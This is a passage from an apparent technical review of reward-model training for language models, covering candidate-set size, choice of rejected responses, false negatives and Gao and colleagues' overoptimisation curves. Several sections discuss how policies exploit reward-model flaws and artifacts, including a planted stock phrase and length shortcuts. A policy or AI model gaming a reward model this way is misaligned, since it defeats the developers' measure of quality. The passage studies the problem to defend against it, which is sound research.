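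These guarantees are weak for language models. In the proof, ρ is one minus the probability under q of the best or the worst response, whichever is less likely. If that probability is one in a million, ρⁿ is 0.99998 at n = 16. The constant in the best-vs-random bound also grows quickly with the range of the scores. For scores between −5 and 5 it is more than three million, so the bound is uninformative until n reaches the thousands. The rewards may well be much closer than the bounds guarantee. But once the target's margins exceed the permitted range, even the best-vs-independent optimum cannot match the closed-form target.

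If labellers sometimes made mistakes, the optimum would be finite again, as long as they occasionally reversed the preference for each pair. The formulas for p_+ and p_w would then no longer hold exactly.

### Larger margins, less informative comparisons

Larger margins make pairs easier to order. In the earlier experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, spacing the true scores evenly helped most with the pairs whose scores had been closest together.

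The drawback of a larger n is lower connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons determine the scores on the test responses. As n grows, the best response wins almost every set. Under best-vs-independent, nearly every comparison then involves that response, and the graph of comparisons turns into a star with the best response at its centre. Under best-vs-worst-independent, the graph shrinks towards a single edge between the best and worst responses, and the responses in between are hardly compared.

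How much connectivity is lost depends on q. For best-vs-independent, the best-of-n paper gives a lower bound proportional to q_minⁿ, where q_min is the smallest probability that q gives to any response. The upper bound is proportional to q(S)ⁿ + q(S), where S contains all responses below some chosen level of quality. Because the term q(S) doesn't shrink with n, the theorem doesn't settle whether connectivity goes to zero, but a star remains connected. In the example, with equal weight on A, B and C at test time, connectivity rises from 1.78 at n = 2 to 2.57 at n = 8, because C is rare and small sets seldom contain it. It then falls to 1.86 at n = 16 and levels off at 1.27. Under best-vs-worst-independent, connectivity does go to zero. In the paper's measurements on synthetic data and UltraFeedback, connectivity fell as n grew.

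When Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected responses in their earlier experiments, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but some datasets with high connectivity also produced poor accuracy. They attribute this to connectivity describing the worst case. A few score functions may be hard to tell apart, but the true one may not be among them.

The best-of-n paper combines margin and connectivity in one bound on accuracy. For best-vs-independent data and any threshold k > 0,

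accuracy ≥ P(|log(F(y)/F(y'))| ≥ k + M/n) − D · K(m)/(n² k² λ).

The probability is over test pairs y and y', λ is the connectivity, and M and D are constants. K(m) measures how much the reward model can overfit, and it shrinks as the number of sets m grows. When m is small, K(m) is large, so dividing it by n² greatly reduces the last term. When m is large, that term is small anyway, so increasing n helps little and may lower λ.

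The bound leaves out another disadvantage of a large n because it treats the range of the scores as fixed, although the target's range grows with n. K(m) contains the factor 1/c_B from the earlier error bound, and this factor grows steeply with the margins. In the example, when n goes from 2 to 8, the change in n² divides the last term by 16, but the change in c_B multiplies it by about 37. The table shows that A wins only about 17 of 1,000 sets of eight, so the estimate of how far A lies below the others depends heavily on those few wins.

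### Choosing n

The researchers recommend a large n when labels are scarce, and a small n with more sets when labels are cheap, for instance because a language model supplies them.

They first tested this on the 16 random vectors from their earlier synthetic experiments, using best-vs-independent pairs, with q and the test distribution both uniform. They averaged the results over 20 runs. Larger n gave higher accuracy when there were few sets. With 8,192 or more sets, n = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 sets it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8. It is unclear how much of that loss is due to connectivity. If 16 equally likely responses each had a freely adjustable score, a star would still have half the connectivity of a graph that compared all pairs equally often. Flat gradients at large margins may account for part of the loss.

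For a more realistic test, the researchers took prompts from UltraFeedback, generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and formed best-vs-random and best-vs-worst pairs. They trained a linear layer on top of the frozen language model and averaged the results over three runs. Larger n again helped when there were few sets. With best-vs-random, 2,048 sets of sixteen gave the same accuracy as 8,192 sets of two, which contain half as many responses. Best-vs-worst did better than best-vs-random with little data and about equally well with more. Experiments with Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models showed the same broad pattern, though results varied more between runs when data were scarce.

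This time, small n eventually matched large n but did not surpass it. The researchers suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs are not spread uniformly over all possible responses. But the two experiments also used different pairing rules, datasets and kinds of reward model, so it is unclear which difference removed the crossover.

The winners in these sets were picked by another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, not by people. Skywork also relabelled the test pairs, so accuracy here means agreement with Skywork. Its choices are consistent with a single set of scores by construction, which suits the theory better than human choices would. The researchers did not optimise a policy against any of the trained reward models and leave the effect on policy optimisation to future work, so the accuracy gains from a larger n are not evidence that the reward is harder to exploit.

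The advice for scarce labels also depends on what counts as a label. The researchers count one winner per set, whatever its size, and say that a tournament can find the best of n responses in about log₂ n pairwise comparisons. But log₂ n is the number of rounds, and a knockout tournament needs n − 1 comparisons, or 15 for a set of sixteen. If people judge two responses at a time, the 2,048 sets of sixteen require 30,720 comparisons, while the 8,192 sets of two require only 8,192. A large n saves labelling effort only if people can quickly pick the winner from the whole set. The researchers suggest that this may be possible with images, but it is harder with long answers.

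#### Large n with automatic labels

Pace and colleagues used large sets for a different reason, to reduce errors in automatic labels. They trained a base preference model on half of the available human comparisons and used it to pick the best and worst of 64 responses to each new prompt. The base model is most likely to order a pair correctly when it is most confident about which response is better. They prove that if its preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, the label on the chosen pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the number of responses grows. With ε = 0.05, that is 90%.

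They then trained new reward models on an equal mix of human and automatic pairs. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose by up to about 2.3%, and they cite Stiennon and colleagues' finding that doubling the human data adds about 1%. GPT-4 and a separately trained preference model judged that the policies also improved, with best-of-64 sampling and with reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that best-vs-worst pairs can help a reward model in actual use, but it does not isolate the effect of n.

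The assumption about ε is strong. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses mildly optimises against the base model, and it favours responses that the model scores too highly. Pace and colleagues partly guard against this by discarding pairs in which either response has too low a probability under the policy.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that best-vs-worst can stop working as n grows. They trained policies with DPO instead of training reward models, and performance stalled or fell as they increased the samples per prompt from 5 to 200. In a separate comparison, the length-adjusted win rate was 42.0% with 400 samples and 48.2% with 5, although the figure for 5 comes from another group's experiment. When they took the rejected response from only 5 samples, the win rate was 49.1%. The drop seems to come more from very bad rejected responses than from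 very good chosen ones. A very bad response may be so easy to tell from the chosen one that the pair teaches the policy little about the distinctions it needs.

### Shaping the base distribution

Raising n increases all margins, but not equally. Under best-vs-independent, the margin between a better response y and a worse one y' is

n · log(F(y)/F(y')) + a term that stays bounded as n grows.

The researchers call F(y) − F(y') the between mass. It is the probability that a draw from q falls between the two responses in quality. The higher this probability, the faster the margin between the two responses grows with n.

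The position of that mass also matters. Suppose one response is better than 10% of q's output and another is better than 20%. Each additional candidate adds about log 2 = 0.69 to their margin. For responses at 80% and 90%, it adds only 0.12, although the same share of q's output lies between them. Best-vs-independent therefore separates bad responses from each other much more strongly than good ones, which is a drawback if a policy mostly chooses among good ones. Best-vs-worst-independent adds a second term, n · log((1 − F⁻(y'))/(1 − F⁻(y))), which separates good responses more strongly than bad ones. With both terms, the margin for each of these pairs grows by 0.81 per candidate.

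A developer who controls q can use this to enlarge the margins that matter most. For safety, where the key comparisons are between harmful and acceptable answers, the researchers advise generating many answers that are flawed but not dangerous. For reasoning, they advise using a model strong enough to produce many nearly correct solutions, but not so strong that it almost always succeeds. For general instructions, they advise spreading the responses over the middle and upper range of quality.

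To test this, they reshaped q by rejecting some of its responses. They ranked the responses to a prompt by reward score, chose a band covering 30% of them, and either favoured or thinned that band. With their settings, favouring a band raises its share to about 68%, and thinning lowers it to about 8%. They then formed best-vs-random pairs with n = 4 and trained each reward model on 512 samples, averaging over ten runs.

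On PKU-SafeRLHF, favouring low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, and favouring high-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy. This fits the advice for safety. On UltraFeedback, using fewer responses from the middle and upper score range helped, and concentrating responses in a band within that range generally hurt. The researchers interpret this as support for spreading responses out, but they call the evidence from the score distributions weaker.

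The reasoning test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Favouring the highest-scoring responses lowered accuracy, as expected. But using fewer mid-scoring responses raised it, which seems to conflict with the advice to generate many nearly correct solutions. The researchers attribute this to q already being strong. Its responses clustered around a reward of 25, which was also the average for the chosen responses in the test pairs, while the rejected ones averaged about 15. Few of q's responses fell between these averages, so even its mid-scoring responses were already at the top of that range. To predict this effect, a developer would need to know the reward distributions of both q's responses and the test pairs.

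The GSM8K test pairs also leave out the cases that matter most for exploitation, those in which a wrong solution outscores the correct one. A policy optimised against Skywork's scores could exploit these errors. The researchers paired a random correct solution with the highest-scoring wrong one, but kept the pair only if the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher. They added this filter because Skywork's scores for correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily, and they did not want test labels that contradicted the reward model they were using as the target.

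## Where should rejected responses come from?

When the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, the Bradley-Terry loss recovers log(p_+(y|x)/p_−(y|x)), where p_+ and p_− are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Collecting larger candidate sets changes p_+. A developer can also change p_− by taking rejected responses from the same prompt, from other prompts, from the current policy, or from a search for responses that the reward model overrates. Each source gives a different p_−, so the choice affects what a high score means as well as how fast the model learns.

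### Other answers to the same prompt

The rejected response usually answers the same prompt as the chosen one. Both are on topic, so the reward model must distinguish them by quality, or by anything that correlates with quality in the data. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used 700,000 preference pairs in which the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time. They note that if 80% of chosen responses were longer, a model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

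A reward model is easier to exploit when different systems write the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one. Half of the strong model's answers open with a polite phrase, compared with 5% of the weak model's, and the opening is unrelated to the rest of the answer. The target then contains log(0.5/0.05) = 2.3 points for using the phrase and log(0.5/0.95) = −0.6 points for leaving it out. A policy can gain 2.9 points by adding the phrase to any answer, however bad. More data of the same kind would not help, because the 2.9 points follow from the correct density ratios.

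How good should the rejected responses be? Pukdee and colleagues varied this in their synthetic data, where the true scores r* lie between −1 and 1. They drew rejected responses with probability proportional to exp(α r*), so a positive α favours good responses ("hard" negatives) and a negative α favours bad ones ("easy" negatives). For each α they adjusted the chosen distribution so that the target stayed r*. The connectivity of the resulting comparisons was:

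| α | −16 | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 0.03 | 0.96 | 2.20 | 3.33 | 3.97 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

Both extremes have low connectivity, and accuracy was poor there. The peak is at α = −0.5 because the chosen distribution must be proportional to exp((α + 1) r*) to keep the target fixed. At α = −0.5 the rejected responses are skewed towards low quality exactly as much as the chosen ones are skewed towards high quality, so the comparisons cover the whole range. At α = 16 both come almost entirely from the best responses, and at α = −16 both come from the worst. The name "easy" is therefore slightly misleading, since a typical pair at α = −16 consists of two bad responses that are hard to tell apart. The sweep is evidence for covering the range of quality, but it does not test pairs of an excellent response and a terrible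 one.

### Answers to other prompts

Responses to other prompts are easy to get, since every training batch is full of them, but they teach the reward to recognize topic rather than quality. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts, no response suits more than one of them, and each rejected response is the chosen response to a random prompt. For any response y that suits prompt x, p_−(y) is then p_+(y|x)/1,000, so its score is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, however often people choose y. This reward detects the topic perfectly but gives good and bad responses on that topic the same score.

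#### Weak negatives alongside strong ones

Mismatched responses can still be useful next to ordinary rejected ones. Hong and colleagues noticed that after DPO training, responses taken from other prompts did not score much below the rejected responses, although people would almost never prefer them. DPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so it has no direct reason to lower the others. Their own loss, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), adds them as weak negatives, while the rejected answers to the same prompt serve as strong negatives:

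L_EPA = −r(x, y_c) + log[exp r(x, y_c) + Σ_strong exp r(x, y) + Σ_weak exp r(x, y)].

Here y_c is the chosen response and r is DPO's log-ratio, β log(π(y|x)/q(y|x)). With one strong negative and no weak ones, this is the DPO loss. The loss pushes down each negative's score with a strength equal to its softmax probability, so a weak negative that already scores very low has almost no effect, and one whose score starts to rise is pushed back down. Hong and colleagues describe the weak negatives as a regularisation term added to DPO. They chose the mixture to fit the theory of energy discrepancy, with strong negatives providing information about the chosen response and weak ones adding variety.

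They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-turbo judges the model's answers to 805 prompts against its own answers, and the table gives the win rate adjusted for length. Before preference training, the model scored 8.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 6.44 on MT-Bench.

| Strong negatives | Weak negatives | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
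|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9.4% | 6.57 |
| 1 | 0 (DPO) | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.1% | 7.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.2% | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.6% | 7.57 |
| 3 | 0 (InfoNCA) | 17.3% | 7.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 22.0% | 7.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 21.3% | 7.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 24.0% | 7.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.5% | 7.19 |
| 3 | 10 | 23.6% | 7.43 |

Weak negatives alone achieve almost nothing, as expected if the reward only detects the topic. Adding two weak negatives to the strong ones improves the results on both benchmarks. Beyond that, the benchmarks give conflicting results. The setting with three strong and eight weak negatives has the best AlpacaEval result in the table, but its MT-Bench score is well below DPO's. For each method, Hong and colleagues kept whichever of three checkpoints did best on MT-Bench, so AlpacaEval is the more independent measure.

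Simpler changes to DPO bring similar gains. Adding a constant margin to the rejected response's score raised DPO to 22.3% on AlpacaEval and 7.67 on MT-Bench. With the same change, EPA scored only slightly higher, at 23.0% and 7.68. A margin of 1.4 multiplies exp r by about 4, so it is roughly like including four copies of the strong negative in the sum. Adding weak negatives to DPO also helped, but less than EPA did.

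One of their experiments bears on exploitation. They varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 and plotted GPT-4's scores against the KL divergence from the starting model. DPO and EPA were indistinguishable at small divergences, but EPA's policies generally scored higher at large ones. DPO's scores also fell rapidly after the first pass over the data, while EPA's peaked after the second and then declined more slowly. But these policies were trained directly on preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a separate reward model trained with weak negatives would withstand optimisation. EPA also needs more memory and computing time than DPO.

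#### Reward models from web text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models using only mismatched text, with no human preferences. They cut mathematical web pages into chunks of 1,536 tokens, using the first 512 tokens of each chunk as the prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the chosen response. The chosen responses from the other chunks in the batch served as rejected responses, so a batch of 32 chunks gave 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. They minimized the average Bradley-Terry loss over these comparisons, plus a small penalty on squared scores.

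The target of such training is log(p(continuation | beginning)/p(continuation)), which measures how well a continuation fits this particular beginning. A coherent error can score as well as a correct solution. Even so, training a model based on Llama-3.2-3B on 11 million tokens of text raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by up to 7.7 percentage points. The gain was 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, which the training text did not cover.

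The model learned less when it could reject responses by topic alone. Fan and colleagues found a best average gain of 7.7 points when they cut the text at arbitrary points, but only 0.8 when they cut it only at sentence boundaries. They explain that cutting at sentence boundaries discarded many passages, so a batch contained unrelated texts that were easy to reject. With arbitrary cuts, neighbouring chunks of the same page often ended up in one batch, and the model had to match each continuation to its beginning. Larger batches also helped, with gains of 1.0, 6.7 and 7.7 points for batches of 8, 16 and 32.

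These gains start from a low base. Untrained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, and the trained version reached 36.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a model of the same size trained on curated preference pairs, scores 74.7%. A 7-billion-parameter model that started from an instruction-tuned network reached 57.0%.

Fan and colleagues also used their rewards to train policies. A 3-billion-parameter policy solved 26.8% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, before reinforcement learning and 42.0% after training on the 7-billion-parameter reward model. The policy reached 39.9% when trained on the same reward model before its web-text training, when its scoring layer was still random, so the web text accounts for about 2 points of the 15-point gain. Training on the smaller Skywork model brought the policy to 43.9%.

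The penalty on squared scores mattered most when the reward model was used to choose among sampled responses. On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling with the penalised model rose with n and then levelled off. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at a small n and eventually fell below that of picking a solution at random, even though the unpenalised model did slightly better on some subsets of RewardBench 2. Fan and colleagues suspect that the penalty removes spuriously high scores, which best-of-n sampling would otherwise select.

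#### Breaking the link between artifacts and winning

Liu and colleagues use responses to other prompts to remove shortcuts such as length. They assume that a preference can depend both on how well each response meets the needs of the prompt and on an artifact, a feature such as length, bold type or a stock opening that has nothing to do with the prompt. If the artifact always accompanies the better response, we cannot tell from ordinary preference data which of the two people care about.

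To fix this, they take each prompt with its two responses and add the response pairs of two other random prompts. The six responses form 15 pairs. One is the original pair, which keeps its label. Eight combine a response written for this prompt with one written for another, and the response written for this prompt counts as the winner. The remaining six contain only responses to other prompts and count as ties.

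Suppose every chosen response in the original data has some artifact and no rejected response does, so the artifact always predicts the winner. Among the 15 pairs, nine contain exactly one response with the artifact. That response wins three, loses two and ties four, so the artifact alone is now almost useless for predicting the winner.

Liu and colleagues claim that training on the enlarged dataset eliminates the artifact's effect on preference. This seems too strong, because a reward model could score responses by topic first and use the artifact only to choose between two on-topic responses. That rule fits all 15 pairs perfectly. It is also the rule a policy could most easily exploit, since a policy's answers are nearly always on topic. The added pairs are consistent with this rule, though they make the shortcut more complicated, which may discourage a network from learning it.

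Liu and colleagues used the method to train a model based on Gemma-2-9b-it that reads two responses at once and predicts which is better. They added only new pairs on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, for a total of 2.4 million examples. Average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat comparisons and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

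They then used both reward models to select responses and to label data for DPO. The win rates are again from AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Use of the reward model | Training data | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Original | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | With added pairs | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Original | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
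| Best of 64 | With added pairs | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Original | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | With added pairs | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

Much of the improvement comes from shorter answers. With DPO, the raw win rate rose by 2 points, while the length-adjusted rate rose by 19. ODIN, an earlier method that handles only length, reached 48.3% in the same DPO test. Leaving out ties hardly changed the results.

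In a further test, the researchers planted an artifact by putting the words "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then retrained both reward models. They added the same words to between 5% and 50% of a policy's responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary model picked responses with the planted words more often than the model trained with the added pairs did. This is direct evidence of resistance to one known shortcut, although a fixed phrase is about the simplest kind of artifact.

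#### Comparing answers to different prompts

The methods so far pair a response from elsewhere with the wrong prompt. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps each response with its own prompt and asks which of two prompt-response pairs is better. In the paper's example, one prompt asks for four fruits other than apples, and the response lists an apple, an orange, a banana and a grape. Another prompt asks for beach activities, and the response is "wear sunscreen, don't litter". An annotator prefers the fruit list because it at least contains fruit, though it would lose to a correct list of fruits.

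They call their method Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), but "joint" refers to the prompt and response together. JPO maximises the probability of the annotator's choice given the two pairs, which makes it a conditional objective in the sense used here. Its loss is

−log σ(β log[π(x_c, y_c)/q(x_c, y_c)] − β log[π(x_r, y_r)/q(x_r, y_r)]),

where (x_c, y_c) is the chosen pair and (x_r, y_r) the rejected one. If the two prompts are the same, this reduces to DPO. Otherwise each logarithm splits into DPO's log-ratio for the response and a similar term for the prompt, log[π(x)/q(x)]. The second term opens a shortcut, since a policy can lower its loss by making the prompts of chosen pairs more likely, without improving its answers.

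Unlike the other sources, comparisons between prompts can make a reward model's scores comparable across prompts. Enough of these comparisons replace the separate arbitrary constant for each prompt with one shared by all prompts. The optimal policy does not depend on these constants, so the comparisons could benefit a policy only through the weights that prompts share.

People find it slightly harder to compare responses to different prompts than responses to the same prompt. Two annotators agreed on 69% of comparisons between summaries of the same Reddit post and 62% of comparisons between summaries of different posts. For helpfulness dialogues, the figures were 70.1% and 68.8%. When Bansal and colleagues trained a Mistral model on comparisons labelled by ChatGPT, JPO's win rate against reference responses was 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on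 dialogues. JPO also needs only one response per prompt.

### A rare flawed response

None of these sources guarantees that training will include the responses a policy will exploit. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 10 to a flawed kind of response, which q produces once in 1,000 draws. Responses of this kind contribute 0.001 × e^10 = 22.0 to the partition function Z, and all other responses contribute 1.6. The flawed responses therefore have 22.0/23.6 = 93% of the probability under p_r, the joint model's distribution of chosen responses, and receive 93% of the joint loss's downward push on scores.

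Suppose a developer approximates the joint loss by using 16 draws from q as negatives. The chance that these draws include the flawed response is 1 − 0.999^16 = 1.6%. If they don't, nothing pushes that response down, as happened with the gibberish response E. When the flawed response is drawn, it receives almost the whole push, so the average push is 0.016 instead of 0.93. With 1,000 draws, the average would be about 0.6.

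So negatives from the base model approximate the joint objective well only for responses that q produces often enough to appear among the draws. Correcting an error quickly takes roughly 1/p draws per update, where p is the response's probability under q. Training for more updates can partly make up for using fewer draws. Over 10,000 updates with 16 draws each, the one-in-a-thousand response appears about 160 times, which may well be enough to correct its score, but a one-in-a-million response has only a 15% chance of appearing at all.

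Draws from p_r itself would solve the problem. The estimate of Z weights each draw by q(y) exp r(y)/p_r(y), which equals Z for every response by the definition of p_r, so a single draw would give the exact answer of 23.6. But it is hard to get such draws without a policy that has already found the flaw.

### The current policy

The policy under training is the natural substitute for p_r, because it shifts towards whatever the reward model currently overrates. Contrasting its responses with better ones trains the reward model on the policy's current mistakes. But if people or a stronger model write every chosen response and the policy generates every rejected one, the reward model can take a shortcut and separate the two by recognising patterns typical of the policy, much as Deng and colleagues warned that a classifier can learn the flaws of q. The reward then becomes log(p_+/π) and changes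 as the policy does. Once the policy's distribution matches that of the chosen responses, this target is zero everywhere and no longer ranks responses. Comparing the policy's responses with one another avoids the shortcut, but someone has to label them.

*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind NCA) uses the policy to select rejected responses but not to write them. The log Z term in a joint objective needs samples, and rejected responses can serve as those samples. With one chosen response and one sample, the estimated loss is the DPO loss. In this view, DPO is a very rough approximation to a joint objective because it uses a single negative to estimate the whole partition function.

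Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, improves on random samples by starting a Markov chain at a real data point and running it for only a few steps. The version by Chen, Liu and colleagues, called MC-PO, takes one step:

1. Take the chosen response and L other candidates for the same prompt.
2. Compute each one's log-ratio under the current policy, r = log(π(y|x)/q(y|x)).
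3. Draw one of them with probability proportional to exp(βr), and use it as the rejected response.

The more the policy currently favours a candidate, the more likely it is to be drawn, so the selection changes during training. Chen, Liu and colleagues call the most favoured candidates hard negatives. They have a larger effect on training because the DPO loss, like the Bradley-Terry loss, has the largest gradients on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Selecting them takes little compute because it needs no gradients.

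Chen, Liu and colleagues report that MC-PO outperforms existing methods on popular alignment benchmarks and that an online version improves on it further. But selection can only find responses that are already in the pool. The flawed response with a score of 10 appears among 16 candidates drawn from q only 1.6% of the time, as before, although selecting in proportion to exp r picks it more than 99% of the time when it does appear. If the dataset was collected once and contains no such response, training will never encounter one.

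"Hard" also means something different here than in the sweep by Pukdee and colleagues. They drew responses with high true scores and found that too many of these left the rest of the range uncovered. MC-PO draws responses with high scores under the current model, which include bad responses that the model scores too highly. When the model is accurate, both methods favor the same responses, and heavy selection should leave the same gap in coverage.

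### Searching for overrated responses

Adversarial training is a more direct approach. A developer searches for bad responses with high scores, adds them to the data as rejected responses and retrains the reward model. EPA, RRM and the offline form of MC-PO all use existing responses, but a search can produce new ones, for instance by training a policy against the reward model or by best-of-n sampling with a large n.

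Searching for high-scoring responses can reduce the labelling needed to find the flawed response. A labeller who reads one random draw from q has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If the reward model first scores 1,000 draws and the labeller reads only the top one, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%, assuming no other response scores above 10. Each judgement is then about 630 times as likely to expose the error. Liu and colleagues apply the same principle on a small scale by keeping only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong.

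However, a person or a more trusted model has to judge the top response a search finds, because the score cannot show whether that response is overrated or really is the best. Pace and colleagues label the top-scoring of 64 responses as the chosen one. Adversarial training would start from much the same responses and try to show that some of them are bad. Without an independent check, labeling the top response as chosen can teach the reward model to repeat its own errors, and adversarial training can teach it to reject excellent answers.

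The contrast can also teach the reward model a shortcut. If the search keeps producing responses with repeated phrases, for example, the model can learn to penalise repetition without correcting its other errors. A policy trained on the retrained model may then exploit those errors. This is a reason to repeat the search after each round of retraining and to vary the search method.

### Rejected responses that are good

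Only the labeller's own comparisons establish that a rejected response was worse than the chosen one. When developers take rejected responses from elsewhere without labelling them, some will be good answers, known as false negatives. Larger batches are more likely to contain at least one. If each response written for a different prompt has a 2% chance of being a good answer to the current prompt, a set of 31 contains at least one false negative 47% of the time.

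Whether false negatives do harm depends on what the score is supposed to measure. They do no harm if it is supposed to measure the density ratio log(p_+/q), because the negatives are then meant to be ordinary draws from q, including good ones.

If the aim is to separate good answers from bad ones, false negatives compress the scale. Suppose that a share ε of the rejected responses come from p_+ and the rest from a distribution of bad answers, p_bad. Writing R for p_+/p_bad, the learned ratio is

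p_+/p_− = 1 / ((1 − ε)/R + ε).

It still increases with R, so the responses keep their order, but it cannot exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, two responses with R = 100 and R = 10 receive scores of 2.2 and 1.7 instead of 4.6 and 2.3. The differences between the best responses shrink the most.

This calculation assumes that false negatives affect all good answers equally. They don't when the negatives are responses to other prompts, because an answer that suits many prompts appears as a negative far more often than one that suits a single prompt. The main concern is refusals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 equally common prompts ask for something dangerous, and people choose the same short refusal 90% of the time on each. The refusal makes up 4.5% of all chosen responses, so its score on a dangerous prompt is log(0.9/0.045) = 3.0. A detailed dangerous answer that people choose 1% of the time, and that fits only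 this prompt, scores log 1,000 = 6.9, almost 4 points higher than the refusal.

Ordinary comparisons can correct this, since labellers reject the dangerous answer when they see it next to the refusal. Liu and colleagues kept all the original pairs, which may be why their model became more accurate on safety. Their labelling rule also carries the opposite risk. It ranks any response written for the prompt above any response written for another, assuming that even the rejected one is acceptable. If the rejected response is dangerous, the rule rewards it for staying on topic.

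Selecting hard negatives makes false negatives more frequent. Suppose 10% of q's answers are excellent and the reward model correctly scores them 2 points above the rest. Drawing negatives in proportion to exp r, rather than at random, raises the share that are excellent from 10% to 0.1 × 7.4/(0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9) = 45%. MC-PO limits this risk by drawing from candidates that already lost to the chosen response. When candidates are unlabelled, more of the hard negatives will be good answers as the reward model improves.

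## How do reward models fail under optimisation?

Researchers measure overoptimisation by pushing a policy towards increasingly high proxy scores and recording the gold reward along the way. Gao and colleagues were the first to do this extensively, in 2022, using a learned gold model in place of human labellers.

### The gold-model experiment

Their gold model came from the InstructGPT project. A language model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations wrote pairs of responses to instructions, and the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as chosen. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10,000 for testing. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled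 the gold scores to a variance of one.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling this is log n − (n − 1)/n, as mentioned earlier, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose no two responses have the same proxy score, and let u be the share of q's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw from q, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u falls below a level t only if all n draws do, which has probability tⁿ, so the density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which sampling changes a response's probability, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm:

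KL = log n + (n − 1) · average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n under the new density. For n = 16 the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. The formula doesn't involve the proxy at all. Picking the best of 16 by a random score moves the policy just as far as picking by an excellent one.

Plotted against d = √KL, the gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd),

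reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

### Where a curve peaks

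The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. That is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3 as illustrative values, the peak is at d = 1.5, or a KL divergence of 2.25, which corresponds to n ≈ 25. The full curve looks like this:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
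| 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.12 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | −0.15 |

Four samples achieve most of the gain. The curve is nearly flat around the peak, so a developer who picks n = 100 instead of 25 loses little. By n = 60,000, the selected responses have the highest proxy scores of all but are worse than the starting policy's ordinary responses.

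The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both before and after the peak. Policy changes unrelated to the reward also add to the divergence, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak.

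### Larger proxies, more data, larger policies

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The gold reward peaks at exp(α/β − 1), so a lower β puts the peak at a greater distance from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

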